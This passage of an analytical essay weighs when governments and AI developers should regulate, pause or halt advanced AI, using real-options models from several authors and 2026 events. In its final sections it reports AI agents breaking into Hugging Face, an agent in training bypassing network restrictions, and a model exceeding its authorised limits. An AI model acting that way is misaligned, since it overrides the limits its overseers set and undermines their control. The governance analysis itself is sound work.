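| Expert staff | Salaries and training | Other work stops | Months to years | Staff leave for industry, skills go out of date |
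| Reporting channels | Small burden on companies, secure storage | Staff time to check and follow up reports | Months, once a law allows them | Loss of the legal basis, incidents that companies fail to notice |
| Systems to verify a halt | Inspectors, chip tracking, exposed secrets | Idle computing power, disputes between states | Probably years | A state withdraws, or AI needs fewer chips |

A government needs time to create a power and more time to use it. The power must exist by the time the window opens, and the window must last long enough for the government to use it. A regulator that needs nine months to investigate, hear the company's reply and issue an order would be too late in a six-month window.

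### The premises of radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well later. Charlie Bullock works at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and wrote the essay with Christoph Winter. They start from four premises:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
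2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology this important to national security will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

The first premise is about the date, and Winter and Bullock leave others to defend it. The premise is modest, since even the LEAP panel's opening rate of 0.029 per year implies about a 25% chance within ten years.

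The second premise makes waiting valuable only if governments will learn something before they have to act. Toby Ord expects the date of transformative AI to remain uncertain until it arrives. If uncertainty about the risks lasts as long, a government that postpones its rules will not write better ones later.

Winter and Bullock support the third premise with the example of nuclear weapons. People who think governments overregulated nuclear power still don't want a free market in nuclear weapons. If oversight is coming anyway, an unprepared government will probably regulate hastily and badly.

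The EU's experience supports the fourth premise. The European Commission opened its AI Office in February 2024 with plans for about 100 staff, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Birou pentru Inteligență Artificială inaugurat la Bruxelles*. The office could not compel developers of general-purpose models to do anything until August 2026. Finding outside experts was slow too. Zenner (2025) describes in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* how member states insisted on national quotas for a panel of 60 scientists, so that even the smallest countries would have a seat. The Commission adopted the rules for the panel in March 2025, and the experts first met in 2026.

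None of the four premises mentions how long the window will last.

### What governments would build

Winter and Bullock put information first. Companies would report sensitive matters, such as the results of internal safety tests, to a government office and publish the rest. Independent auditors would later check the companies' safety plans and whether the companies follow them. Employees could report serious dangers without fear of dismissal even when nobody had broken a law, as American railway workers already can. California's current law protects only certain employees, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks.

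Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important factor. They argue that governments should recruit more skilled people than they need today, pay them better, and keep a "reserve corps" of private experts to call on in an emergency. They also want Congress to give CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, a permanent legal basis and more money. CAISI's British counterpart has about ten times its current funding. For model security, they propose voluntary standards, with federal grants and contracts reserved for companies that meet them.

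The remaining measures keep the law adaptable. Legislators could write rules that take effect only when a named trigger occurs, or let an agency update the definition of the models a law covers. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The bill would not have covered this model, and changing the threshold would have required another bill.

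Winter and Bullock also oppose banning state AI laws before there is a federal replacement. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a ban, originally meant to last ten years, from a budget bill. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a ban would have been hard to reverse.

### Why building early need not mean regulating little

The fourth premise supports starting now, but how strongly depends on when the window opens. Suppose another government needs two and a half years, as the EU did between opening its office and gaining its powers. At the LEAP panel's rate, it has a 93% chance of being ready before the window opens if it starts now, or 88% if it waits two years. At the AI Futures Project's rate of at least 0.61, the chances are at most 22% and 6%. Waiting reduces the chance of being ready more if the window is close, but in that case the full programme will probably be late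 even if it starts now. A government that expects an early window should begin with whatever it can finish in months.

The case for building capacity does not by itself support regulating little. A government could build capacity and impose rules at the same time, and enforcing the rules would give its staff practice. To argue against early rules, Winter and Bullock need to show that such rules would do more harm than good. They cite a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete, and they add that bad rules are hard to remove. Restrictions in democracies might also leave the research to authoritarian states. In a web preview of their essay, Winter and Bullock also list the assumption that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The full essay leaves this assumption off the list but relies on the similar observation that new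 technologies have usually done more good than harm.

A hypothetical example distinguishes the two conclusions. Suppose there is a 20% chance that strict rules will prove necessary, and that suitable rules would then prevent a harm of 100. Rules in force also cause a loss of c in innovation, whether or not they are needed. Rules written today have a 60% chance of suiting the AI that arrives. A government that waits to learn whether rules are needed will write suitable ones, but has only a probability s of acting in time. Both approaches need the same agency, so its cost doesn't affect the comparison. Regulating now has an expected value of 12 − c, and waiting has an expected value of 0.2 × s × (100 − c).

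| Cost of the rules (c) | Value of regulating now | Chance of acting in time (s) above which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 11% |
| 4 | 8 | 42% |
| 1 | 11 | 56% |

A government should usually delay costly rules, but it should adopt cheap ones now unless it is likely to act in time later. This fits Winter and Bullock's support for adopting reporting requirements now, since these cost companies little. For rules in between, whether to wait depends on s, which nobody has estimated.

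In a short window, s may be low even for a government that follows all of Winter and Bullock's advice. They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers, although they admit that the classic catastrophes call above all for quick executive action. They fear that a government would abuse such powers, and they think the US Department of War was already doing so in its contract dispute with Anthropic. The US government could therefore enter the window well informed but with little authority to act, and would have to wait for Congress. Waiting might work in a six-year window but probably not in a six-month one.

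Winter and Bullock also urge governments to spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation. They argue that the stakes are high enough to justify even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted. But stakes that high would also justify early rules that substantially reduce innovation, unless the lost innovation matters as much as the danger. Winter and Bullock think it might, because powerful AI could prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Political capital is also scarcer than money, and a legislator who uses it on a hiring law may have none left for a law on model security.

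### The real-options case for passing no AI bills yet

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, reached a different conclusion from the same theory. His essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, responds to the worry that technology moves faster than law. He argues that regulators hold a real option because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. A new rule therefore has to do enough good to make up for the flexibility lost by adopting it. He concludes that with a new technology, it is often best to wait and see where problems arise.

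Winter and Bullock accept all of this. They disagree with Rinehart about whether governments will still be able to act later. Rinehart thinks governments already have what they need, including consumer protection law, the power to recall products, and more than 500 federal rules, standards and other documents that bear on AI. In McDonald and Siegel's terms, Rinehart describes an opportunity that never expires. Winter and Bullock think governments hold only part of the option and need years to acquire the rest.

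In the example above, a small improvement is enough to justify some new capacity. If the rules cost 10 and the agency costs 1, building the agency is worthwhile when it raises the chance of acting in time by at least about six percentage points. To disagree, Rinehart would have to believe that existing powers are nearly as good as any a government could add.

Recent American experience counts against that. Under President Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Existing agencies can change too. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, pointed out that the Supreme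 Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which has long handled technology cases.

These examples also pose a problem for Winter and Bullock's argument, because a new president could dismantle new capacity just as easily. Capacity that Congress writes into law should last longer, but it is harder to create.

Rinehart says that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. Like Winter and Bullock, he wants governments to find out more before they restrict anything. But detection takes resources, and finding a danger helps only if someone can still stop it. Once thieves have copied a model, nobody can recall it the way a manufacturer recalls a faulty car. Rinehart doesn't discuss when a critical period might come or how long it might last. Following his advice carries little risk if the window is decades away, but much more if it is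 near or short.

### An off switch for AI development

Unlike Winter and Bullock, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants governments to build the capacity to halt AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its Technical Governance Team proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide. A legitimate authority, such as the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, would decide whether to use it.

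The team describes three stages of a halt, each of which needs its own preparation:

- Emergency measures against an immediate threat, such as an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's control.
- A pause of months to years, which would buy time for longer-term solutions.
- A moratorium of years or decades, until researchers can show that it is safe to continue.

Governments would need to know where the specialised chips are, check what their owners use them for, and be able to shut down a project that breaks the rules.

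MIRI's team believes that AI will probably cause human extinction on its present course and that a halt is the best way to avoid it. The team recognises that most of the world disagrees, so its main request is that humanity "preserve the option to halt". Governments can build the capacity to halt AI without committing to use it, and supporters need not agree on how great the danger is. Someone who sees only a 5% chance of ever wanting a halt should still be willing to pay up to 5% of what a timely halt would then be worth. The monitoring needed for a halt could also help against terrorists and the spread of dangerous capabilities, so the money would not be wasted even if nobody ever called a halt.

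The argument is sound as far as it goes, but this option is unusually difficult to keep open. States would have to let others inspect their data centres before they had agreed on any danger, and much of the political difficulty of a halt would come at that stage. MIRI's team concedes that nobody has drawn up a detailed design and that its precedents are imperfect. States banned biological weapons and phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, but the short-term benefits of both were modest compared with those of AI.

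The option could also expire before anyone uses it. Chip monitoring works best while the most advanced AI needs enormous numbers of chips, and the team lists future computing needs among its most important open questions.

Some international work has begun on the parts of this capacity that are useful even without a halt. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen committed the EU to working with Canada, the UK and others on verifying advanced models and on early warning. She announced partnerships and a meeting with AI companies, but did not announce any power to make anyone stop.

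### Misuse, disuse and deterred investment

Holding an option never leaves an investor worse off, apart from its price, because nobody else can exercise it, but the people who build a government's power to regulate or halt AI may not be the ones who use it. Bullock compares this worry to giving the government a hammer and hoping it doesn't start imagining nails. He and Winter reply that elected bodies should supervise the agencies, and that staff, tests and reporting channels are hard to abuse. MIRI's team similarly responds to the fear that dictators would take over an off switch by proposing that many states control it jointly under rules that bind them equally.

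The strength of these replies depends on the kind of misuse. In the example, suppose the rules cost 10 and new capacity raises the chance of acting in time from 10% to 50%, for a net gain of 6.2. Needless regulation would cancel that gain only if the agency imposed strict rules in more than three quarters of the cases that didn't need them. But if the misuse were an abuse of power as harmful as the catastrophe, a 6.2% chance of it would cancel the gain. So the objection is weak when the capacity consists of expert staff, but serious when it includes emergency powers or an off switch.

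The opposite worry is that agencies will never use their powers. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, offers some evidence. The Commission has supervised platforms under it since April 2023 and opened more than a dozen proceedings, some lasting years. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, the Commission has made 20 preliminary findings of a breach but fined only three companies. The Commission answers that its decisions must hold up in court and that it wants better services, not fines. It recently closed a case against Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, promised changes.

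A government can use its power to regulate or halt AI as a threat, but threats also take time to work. Years of negotiation may be acceptable for a social network, but if the window for AI lasts only 12 months, they would amount to never using the power. Rules that take effect automatically at a trigger would avoid the delay, but they could respond to the wrong event.

A third problem, as Rinehart notes, is that the regulator's option creates uncertainty for companies, many of which would prefer clear rules. In McDonald and Siegel's model, if the threat of regulation made a project's value more volatile, a company would require a higher value before investing. Bullock replies that an unprepared government isn't predictable either. If rapid progress frightens the public into demanding regulation, companies may prefer officials who can respond competently and narrowly.

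His reply is convincing for reporting and expertise, which reduce the chance of a clumsy response. It is less convincing for broad powers to redefine which models a law covers. Earlier versions of SB 1047 made that definition easier to update. Legislators probably added the $100 million figure to reassure start-ups, and it gave companies more certainty but made the definition less flexible.

### Europe's powers since August 2026

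The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a real option of this kind over general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three increasingly severe powers. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code. Finally, it can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

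Developers had to obey the rules from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It used that year to hold compliance talks with developers. The Commission writes in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that talks remain its first choice, and that it may use its powers when talks are not enough.

Maintaining the option to regulate or halt AI costs little compared with the risks it covers. The two most relevant units of the EU's AI Office employ 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Christoph considers the office badly understaffed and cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise AI models by 2030.

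The Commission used its mildest power, requesting information, almost immediately. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began, though others give 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* that one set went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. That set covered security, outside testing and how companies monitor models already on sale. A second set covered copyright and training data.

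So far, the Commission has only warned that it could use its stronger powers. In September, after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about this and similar incidents. Three days later, Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that investigations are possible (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She did not mention any finding of a breach, order or fine.

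Her remarks also reveal a weakness in the reporting channel. Companies must report serious incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic had done so, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. A reporting duty also doesn't help when companies don't know what their own agents are doing, which she said sometimes happens.

The law may not cover the most important cases either. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts think the exemption applies to these incidents. A Commission official disagrees, arguing that the Act can apply once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. The answer matters a great deal because, during the window, a company's most powerful systems may be doing AI research internally long before it sells them.

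The Commission sent its specific questions almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Part of that delay was legal, because its powers began only in August, and both companies had already supplied some documents voluntarily. Still, four months is a third of a 12-month window and two thirds of a 6-month one, and the Commission would still have had to read the answers, evaluate a model and defend any order in court. To shorten this process, the Commission could decide which incidents justify an immediate evaluation and put evaluators under contract before the window opens.

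## How pauses and rival developers change the value of waiting

Developers can slow down or pause, so they partly control the window's length. An order that takes months to issue is less of a problem if the developer stops work in the meantime. But a developer that pauses holds dangerous systems for longer, and a rival may use the time to catch up.

### When an extra month is worth having

Suppose a developer stops building stronger systems for a month. Its safety researchers learn something that will make every later system less dangerous, but the systems it already has could cause a catastrophe during that month. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes the value of the month as

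mA − w.

A month's pause is worthwhile if mA is greater than w, where A is the total risk still to come, m is the share of that risk that the month's research removes, and w is the risk of holding the current systems for the month.

This formula expresses risk as a hazard, which converts to a probability in the same way as the opening rate. For example, a total hazard of 1.386 means a 75% chance of catastrophe.

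Gan applies the formula to an 18-month takeoff, from AI that automates all software engineering to AI that dominates top experts. Halstead modelled this interval, which only roughly matches the window. At full speed, the takeoff carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause reduces the hazard by 0.117. From month 15.9, a month's pause has negative value, because the current system is itself dangerous by then and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

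The result also depends on what the developer does during the pause. If it moves the computing power it uses for capability research to safety, it learns roughly twice as fast, and a pause can help until month 16.7. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers, a pause can help only until month 14.8. These dates count from the start of takeoff, so the formula depends on the window's length and would be the same whether the window opened in 2027 or 2045.

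### Bostrom's case for a brief, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Waiting is also dangerous for them, because about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that superintelligence might cure.

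He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and that success would permanently give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, raising their life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%.

If people can choose the date, they can wait while safety work makes the launch less dangerous. Let p be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let d₀ be the present death rate, 1/40 a year, and d₁ the rate after success, 1/1,400. Waiting pays for as long as the remaining risk is above (d₀ − d₁)/(d₀ + r), so the best delay is

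(1/r) × ln[p(d₀ + r)/(d₀ − d₁)],

or zero if that is negative. The table applies the formula to several cases.

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | No delay | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

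Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety work is fairly slow. Fast work doesn't require a long delay, and when the work is very slow, people usually die waiting for an improvement too small to justify the wait.

This version assumes that someone could launch superintelligence today. In a fuller model, Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from a pause after it is built. He expects safety research to advance very fast for some weeks or months once researchers can study the real system and use it as an assistant, then fairly fast for about a year, and slowly after that. The best pause usually starts when AGI is ready and lasts from a few months to a few years. In some cases, hurrying to AGI is worthwhile because the productive period starts sooner.

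To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI arrives with a 30% risk, and safety work then reduces that risk at a rate of 90% a year for four months, 50% a year for the next twelve, and 10% a year after that. The best pause is 16 months, which lowers the risk to 7%. The same delay before AGI existed, with safety work reducing the risk by 10% a year, would have lowered it only to 26%.

Bostrom also adds safety tests that more dangerous systems fail more often. The developer then does best to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Fixing the length of the delay in advance wastes this information, so a pause is most valuable as an option whose length depends on the test results.

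The main criticism of Bostrom's argument is that its person-affecting view leaves out everyone yet to be born, who would lose far more from extinction than from a few years' delay. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk, but he leaves applying that view to the present question for later. If the only downside of delay is a 0.1% chance each year of extinction from some other cause, and AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 38 years instead of 9.4. His advice to keep the pause brief therefore follows largely from whose interests he counts. His advice to pause late doesn't depend on that choice, but it does assume a burst of safety progress that nobody has yet observed.

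Another weakness is that most of his calculations allow for catastrophe only at launch, when AGI could also escape or be stolen while its developer is holding it back. In the example above, adding a 1% monthly chance that the system kills everyone during the pause cuts the best pause from 16 months to 4. Bostrom does test a version in which the world becomes more dangerous once AGI exists, and the best pauses are shorter in that version too.

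He lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again. Work may move to less scrupulous developers. Chips and better algorithms may accumulate, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. He sees the fewest of these dangers when the leading developer pauses by using up its own lead, since that pause ends once a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, and the pause in the example would take 16.

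### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

In Gan's model, a regulator wants to promise that the monthly hazard of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of AI development will arrive more than 12 months late. The limit is 12 months because a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. The regulator must commit to both promises before knowing how productive safety research is.

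The two promises can conflict, as a short calculation shows:

1. With no safety research at all, merely holding the final system of the takeoff would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.0492, or about 1.6% a month for each of three leading companies. Research therefore has to divide the hazard by 57, which means halving it 5.8 times.
2. If the developer puts all its computing power into safety and research is as productive as Gan's baseline, each halving takes 2.9 months. All 5.8 take about 17 months.
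3. The takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so the developer has 30 months.

Seventeen months of research at the baseline rate fit into 30 months only if research is at least 57% as productive as the baseline. Below that, no plan can keep both promises. Even 57% may be too little, because the calculation assumes that safety research gets all the computing power for the whole 30 months, leaving none for building the systems.

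Gan therefore constructs a plan that works, which he calls learn-then-replay. For the first year, the developer stops advancing and puts everything into safety research on the system it already has. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much. It can then repeat the original 18 months of development at the original speed with 12.5% of its computing power, instead of the 50% it would have needed before, and put the rest into safety. This plan keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as the baseline. Between 57% and 69%, nobody knows whether any plan can keep both.

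At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed and baseline productivity. It gives up 13% of the value of the developer's services over five years, and all of it over two years because customers get nothing until month 30. If the regulator can be sure that research is at least as productive as the baseline, a gentler plan with 7.5 months of learning also leaves an 8% risk but gives up only 4.1% of the five-year value.

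These numbers come from judgements by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. The forecasters supplied the 18 months, the 75%, the year of delay, and a guess that a government cap on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40%. For his baseline, Gan treated that cap as equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculated how productive research would have to be to reach 40%. Many people think the danger is far smaller, and he cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. Because he sets the ceiling so that obeying it takes exactly a year of delay, assuming a smaller danger also lowers the ceiling and leaves the 57% and 69% unchanged.

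The length of the takeoff makes more difference. If it lasts 36 months, the two thresholds fall to 50% and 59%, but learning first gives up 43% of five-year services. A short takeoff would be harder for the regulator. If the final system needed the same protection after 6 months, the developer would have 18 months to do 17 months of research, and productivity below about 96% of the baseline would break one of the promises. A smaller lead also raises the minimum, from 57% to 72% with an 18-month takeoff and 6 months of permitted delay.

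### Whether to pause early or late

Gan's best plan puts the pause at the start, rather than at the end as Bostrom recommends. Gan's scenario has no burst of safety progress at the end, and it includes the risk from every system along the way. In this scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with research computing power moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and starting the pause later does not lower it further.

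Gan then tries assumptions closer to Bostrom's: safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, and half of what researchers learned at the start goes out of date. The best time to pause moves to month 9.2, but the chance of catastrophe is only three percentage points lower than with an immediate pause (27% rather than 30%). Bostrom's advice depends on a larger burst of safety progress than this, or on systems that are fairly safe to hold.

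A late pause can also begin after the developer has broken its promise. At full speed, the hazard passes Gan's ceiling in month 13. If the ceiling is about three times as high, at 0.15 a month, and the last paragraph's other assumptions hold, a 12-month pause keeps both promises only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it began earlier, the year's research would protect the final systems too little. To start the pause within those ten weeks, a developer would have to know exactly where it was in the takeoff, and the dispute over whether the critical period has already begun suggests that it would not.

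Knowledge gained early from weak systems may not protect strong ones. If half of that knowledge is lost during the takeoff, learn-then-replay needs research 7% more productive than the baseline. The case for an early pause is therefore strongest for security, monitoring and methods that carry over to new designs.

### What gives way when research is unproductive

If a regulator sets only a ceiling, the length of the delay can vary. In Gan's simulation, a developer that slows down just enough to obey the ceiling finishes 12 months late at baseline productivity, 25 months late at half that productivity and 52 months late at a quarter. A rival a year behind would overtake it in both slower cases.

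The delay can increase the total risk even without a rival. A low hazard adds up if it lasts long enough, and a hazard that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would give a 77% chance of catastrophe. If research is a quarter as productive as the baseline, and full speed still carries a 75% risk, the ceiling raises the total risk by 20 percentage points. A cap on the total risk would avoid this, though it would face the same deadline.

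By contrast, rules that fix how a developer divides its computing power make it possible to predict how late each stage will be, but not how safe. One proposal reserves at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the risk by about five points, because the developer spends longer with each dangerous system. Before choosing a rule, a regulator needs to decide whether it would rather miss its risk target or its time target.

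Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) deals with a different unknown, how society will learn how dangerous a technology is. According to Gan's summary, an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across the possible ways of learning. Because the limit can change, a regulator need not predict whether the evidence will arrive gradually or in one alarming test. Like Wald's rule, it may be too cautious if the worst case is unlikely. The speed limit affects how long the window lasts, and it helps only if the developers that matter obey it.

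### How a rival removes the option to wait

In Gan's model the rival is only a deadline. David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the rival a second player who is also deciding whether to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the first player wins a prize V while the second gets nothing. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The expected results are

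- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the player who deploys first
- −(1 − π)D for the player who waits.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is.

Suppose π is 0.8, V is 100, I is 10 and D is 1,000. The expected value is 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 for deploying first and −200 for waiting. Both players rush to deploy because each would rather lose 130 than 200, even though they would lose nothing if neither deployed.

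Tan calls the prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, players race for any prize above 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value only above 262.5. If D doubles, the upper figure rises to 512.5 and the lower one stays where it is. A worse catastrophe therefore prevents no deployments and makes more of them irrational. (A sign is reversed in the published proof, but the region does widen.)

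The foundation in the earlier examples gained by waiting because it avoided paying for a useless technique. In this game, a player who waits avoids only the cost of deployment and has no real option, because a rival can deploy anyway and its mistake does as much harm as the player's own.

Good intentions can make the race worse. Suppose a player believes that its own system is safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Going first then also reduces the probability of catastrophe by 0.1, which is worth 100 to the player. It would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, and the more it feared catastrophe, the more it would want to go first. Tan calls this the saviour premium. Both players can have this motive if each believes its own system is safer, though at least one of them would be wrong.

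He also expects warning shots, disasters that fall short of the worst, to have little effect, because the winner still takes everything. If an accident convinced both players that D was ten times as large, nothing would change. If it convinced them that π was 0.5 instead of 0.8, the smallest prize worth racing for would rise only from 12.5 to 20.

The model covers one decision, made when a system is ready to deploy, which would be near the end of the window. It includes no uncertainty about the window's date or length. Tan presents it as a real-options model, but he derives his thresholds by comparing results at a single moment, without valuing what a player might learn by waiting.

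### Liability and shared prizes

Liability can deter deployment in this game because only the player who deploys bears it, so it doesn't cancel out when that player compares deploying with waiting. If the first player must pay P after a catastrophe, its advantage over waiting shrinks to πV − I − (1 − π)P. In the example, this advantage is 70 − 0.2P, which reaches zero when P is 350.

Tan sets P at 2D, the combined loss of both players. With P at 2,000, going first is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 512.5. At that threshold, the expected prize equals the deployment cost plus both players' expected losses, so a selfish player would deploy only when doing so was worthwhile for the pair.

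Tan argues that the threat of damages can deter a developer even though nobody could collect them after human extinction. A developer cannot tell beforehand whether its mistake would cause a survivable disaster or extinction, so fear of paying for the first also guards against the second. But a developer can lose no more in damages than it owns. In the example, a company with assets of 300 would still go ahead, because a 20% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 60, less than the 70 it gains from going first.

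A government could avoid this problem by charging companies before any disaster. It could demand 70 from any company that deploys without a safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. In the example, this deters as strongly as a liability of 350, and someone would still be there to collect it. But neither measure applies to a rival in another country, and Tan's players are sovereign, so states would have to agree on liability before it could restrain them.

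Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. In his example, going first has no advantage if the second player is sure of receiving 44% of the prize. But the loser would have to trust a winner who, by Tan's own assumption, would dominate every field and could ignore its promises.

### Testing the assumptions

The catastrophe cancels only if the rival is certain to deploy when the other player waits. Let q be the probability that it does, and suppose that nobody loses anything if both hold back. In the example, waiting now costs 200q, and deploying first is better only if

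70 > 200 × (1 − q), which means q > 65%.

If D doubles, the figure rises to 82.5%. A bigger catastrophe therefore restrains a player unless that player is sure its restraint would be pointless. The calculation understates the case for waiting because it ignores the safety research both players could do in the meantime.

Tan discusses a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which describes a game where mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of going first. He answers that their players have yet to start racing, whereas his are already in a race and each assumes the other will accelerate, which amounts to setting q to 100%. The underlying disagreement is whether one developer's restraint makes another's more likely, and his model cannot settle it. Inspections and an off switch would matter because they let each side see whether the other has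 stopped.

Tan also assumes that the second player gets almost nothing and could deploy at any moment. So far, several companies have sold leading models at the same time, and coming second has been profitable. That may not hold for systems that can improve themselves. Even then, a rival that is really six months behind cannot deploy today, so the leader can wait for up to six months without losing the race. The option to wait disappears only when the two are level.

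### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's policy was once to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new condition limits Anthropic to roughly the kind of pause that Bostrom finds least dangerous, in which a leader uses up its own lead. It also removes the promise where rivals most need it. When two developers are level, each will hold back only if it thinks the other probably will too, and an unconditional pledge was some evidence that Anthropic would. But no pledge by one company can do much if the others ignore it. If q was already near 100%, keeping the old pledge would have lost Anthropic its position without making anyone safer.

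Several AI incidents over the summer look like warning shots. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had discovered similar incidents of its own, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

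So developers do sometimes stop after an accident, which counts against the strongest version of Tan's claim. But these pauses were short and partial, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the hold ended. In Gan's scenario, even a complete two-week halt to capability research at the start of the takeoff would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 74%, or to 72% if the freed computing power went to safety. The incidents also exposed the companies themselves to investigations and angry victims. They therefore resemble liability cases more closely, and are poor evidence that a company would stop for a danger that fell equally on everyone.

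On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI promised to match it. Neither company committed to slowing down alone. One would expect this from Tan's model, since a developer gives up little of its lead by admitting an evaluator.

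OpenAI then went further than it had in August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by suspending all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

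This pause had no fixed end and depended on a safety condition, so it resembled a risk ceiling more than a two-week break. It was also one company's decision. Google announced its next leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, though it restricted access at first. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September was voluntary and covered internal controls and outside auditors.

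All of these pauses came before AI had clearly taken over most research. Any time they gained would therefore delay the start of the window without changing its length much, unless the safety work done in that time makes developers more willing to stop later. Even the delay is doubtful, because the AI Futures Project's forecast dates for the superhuman AI researcher moved earlier between August and November.
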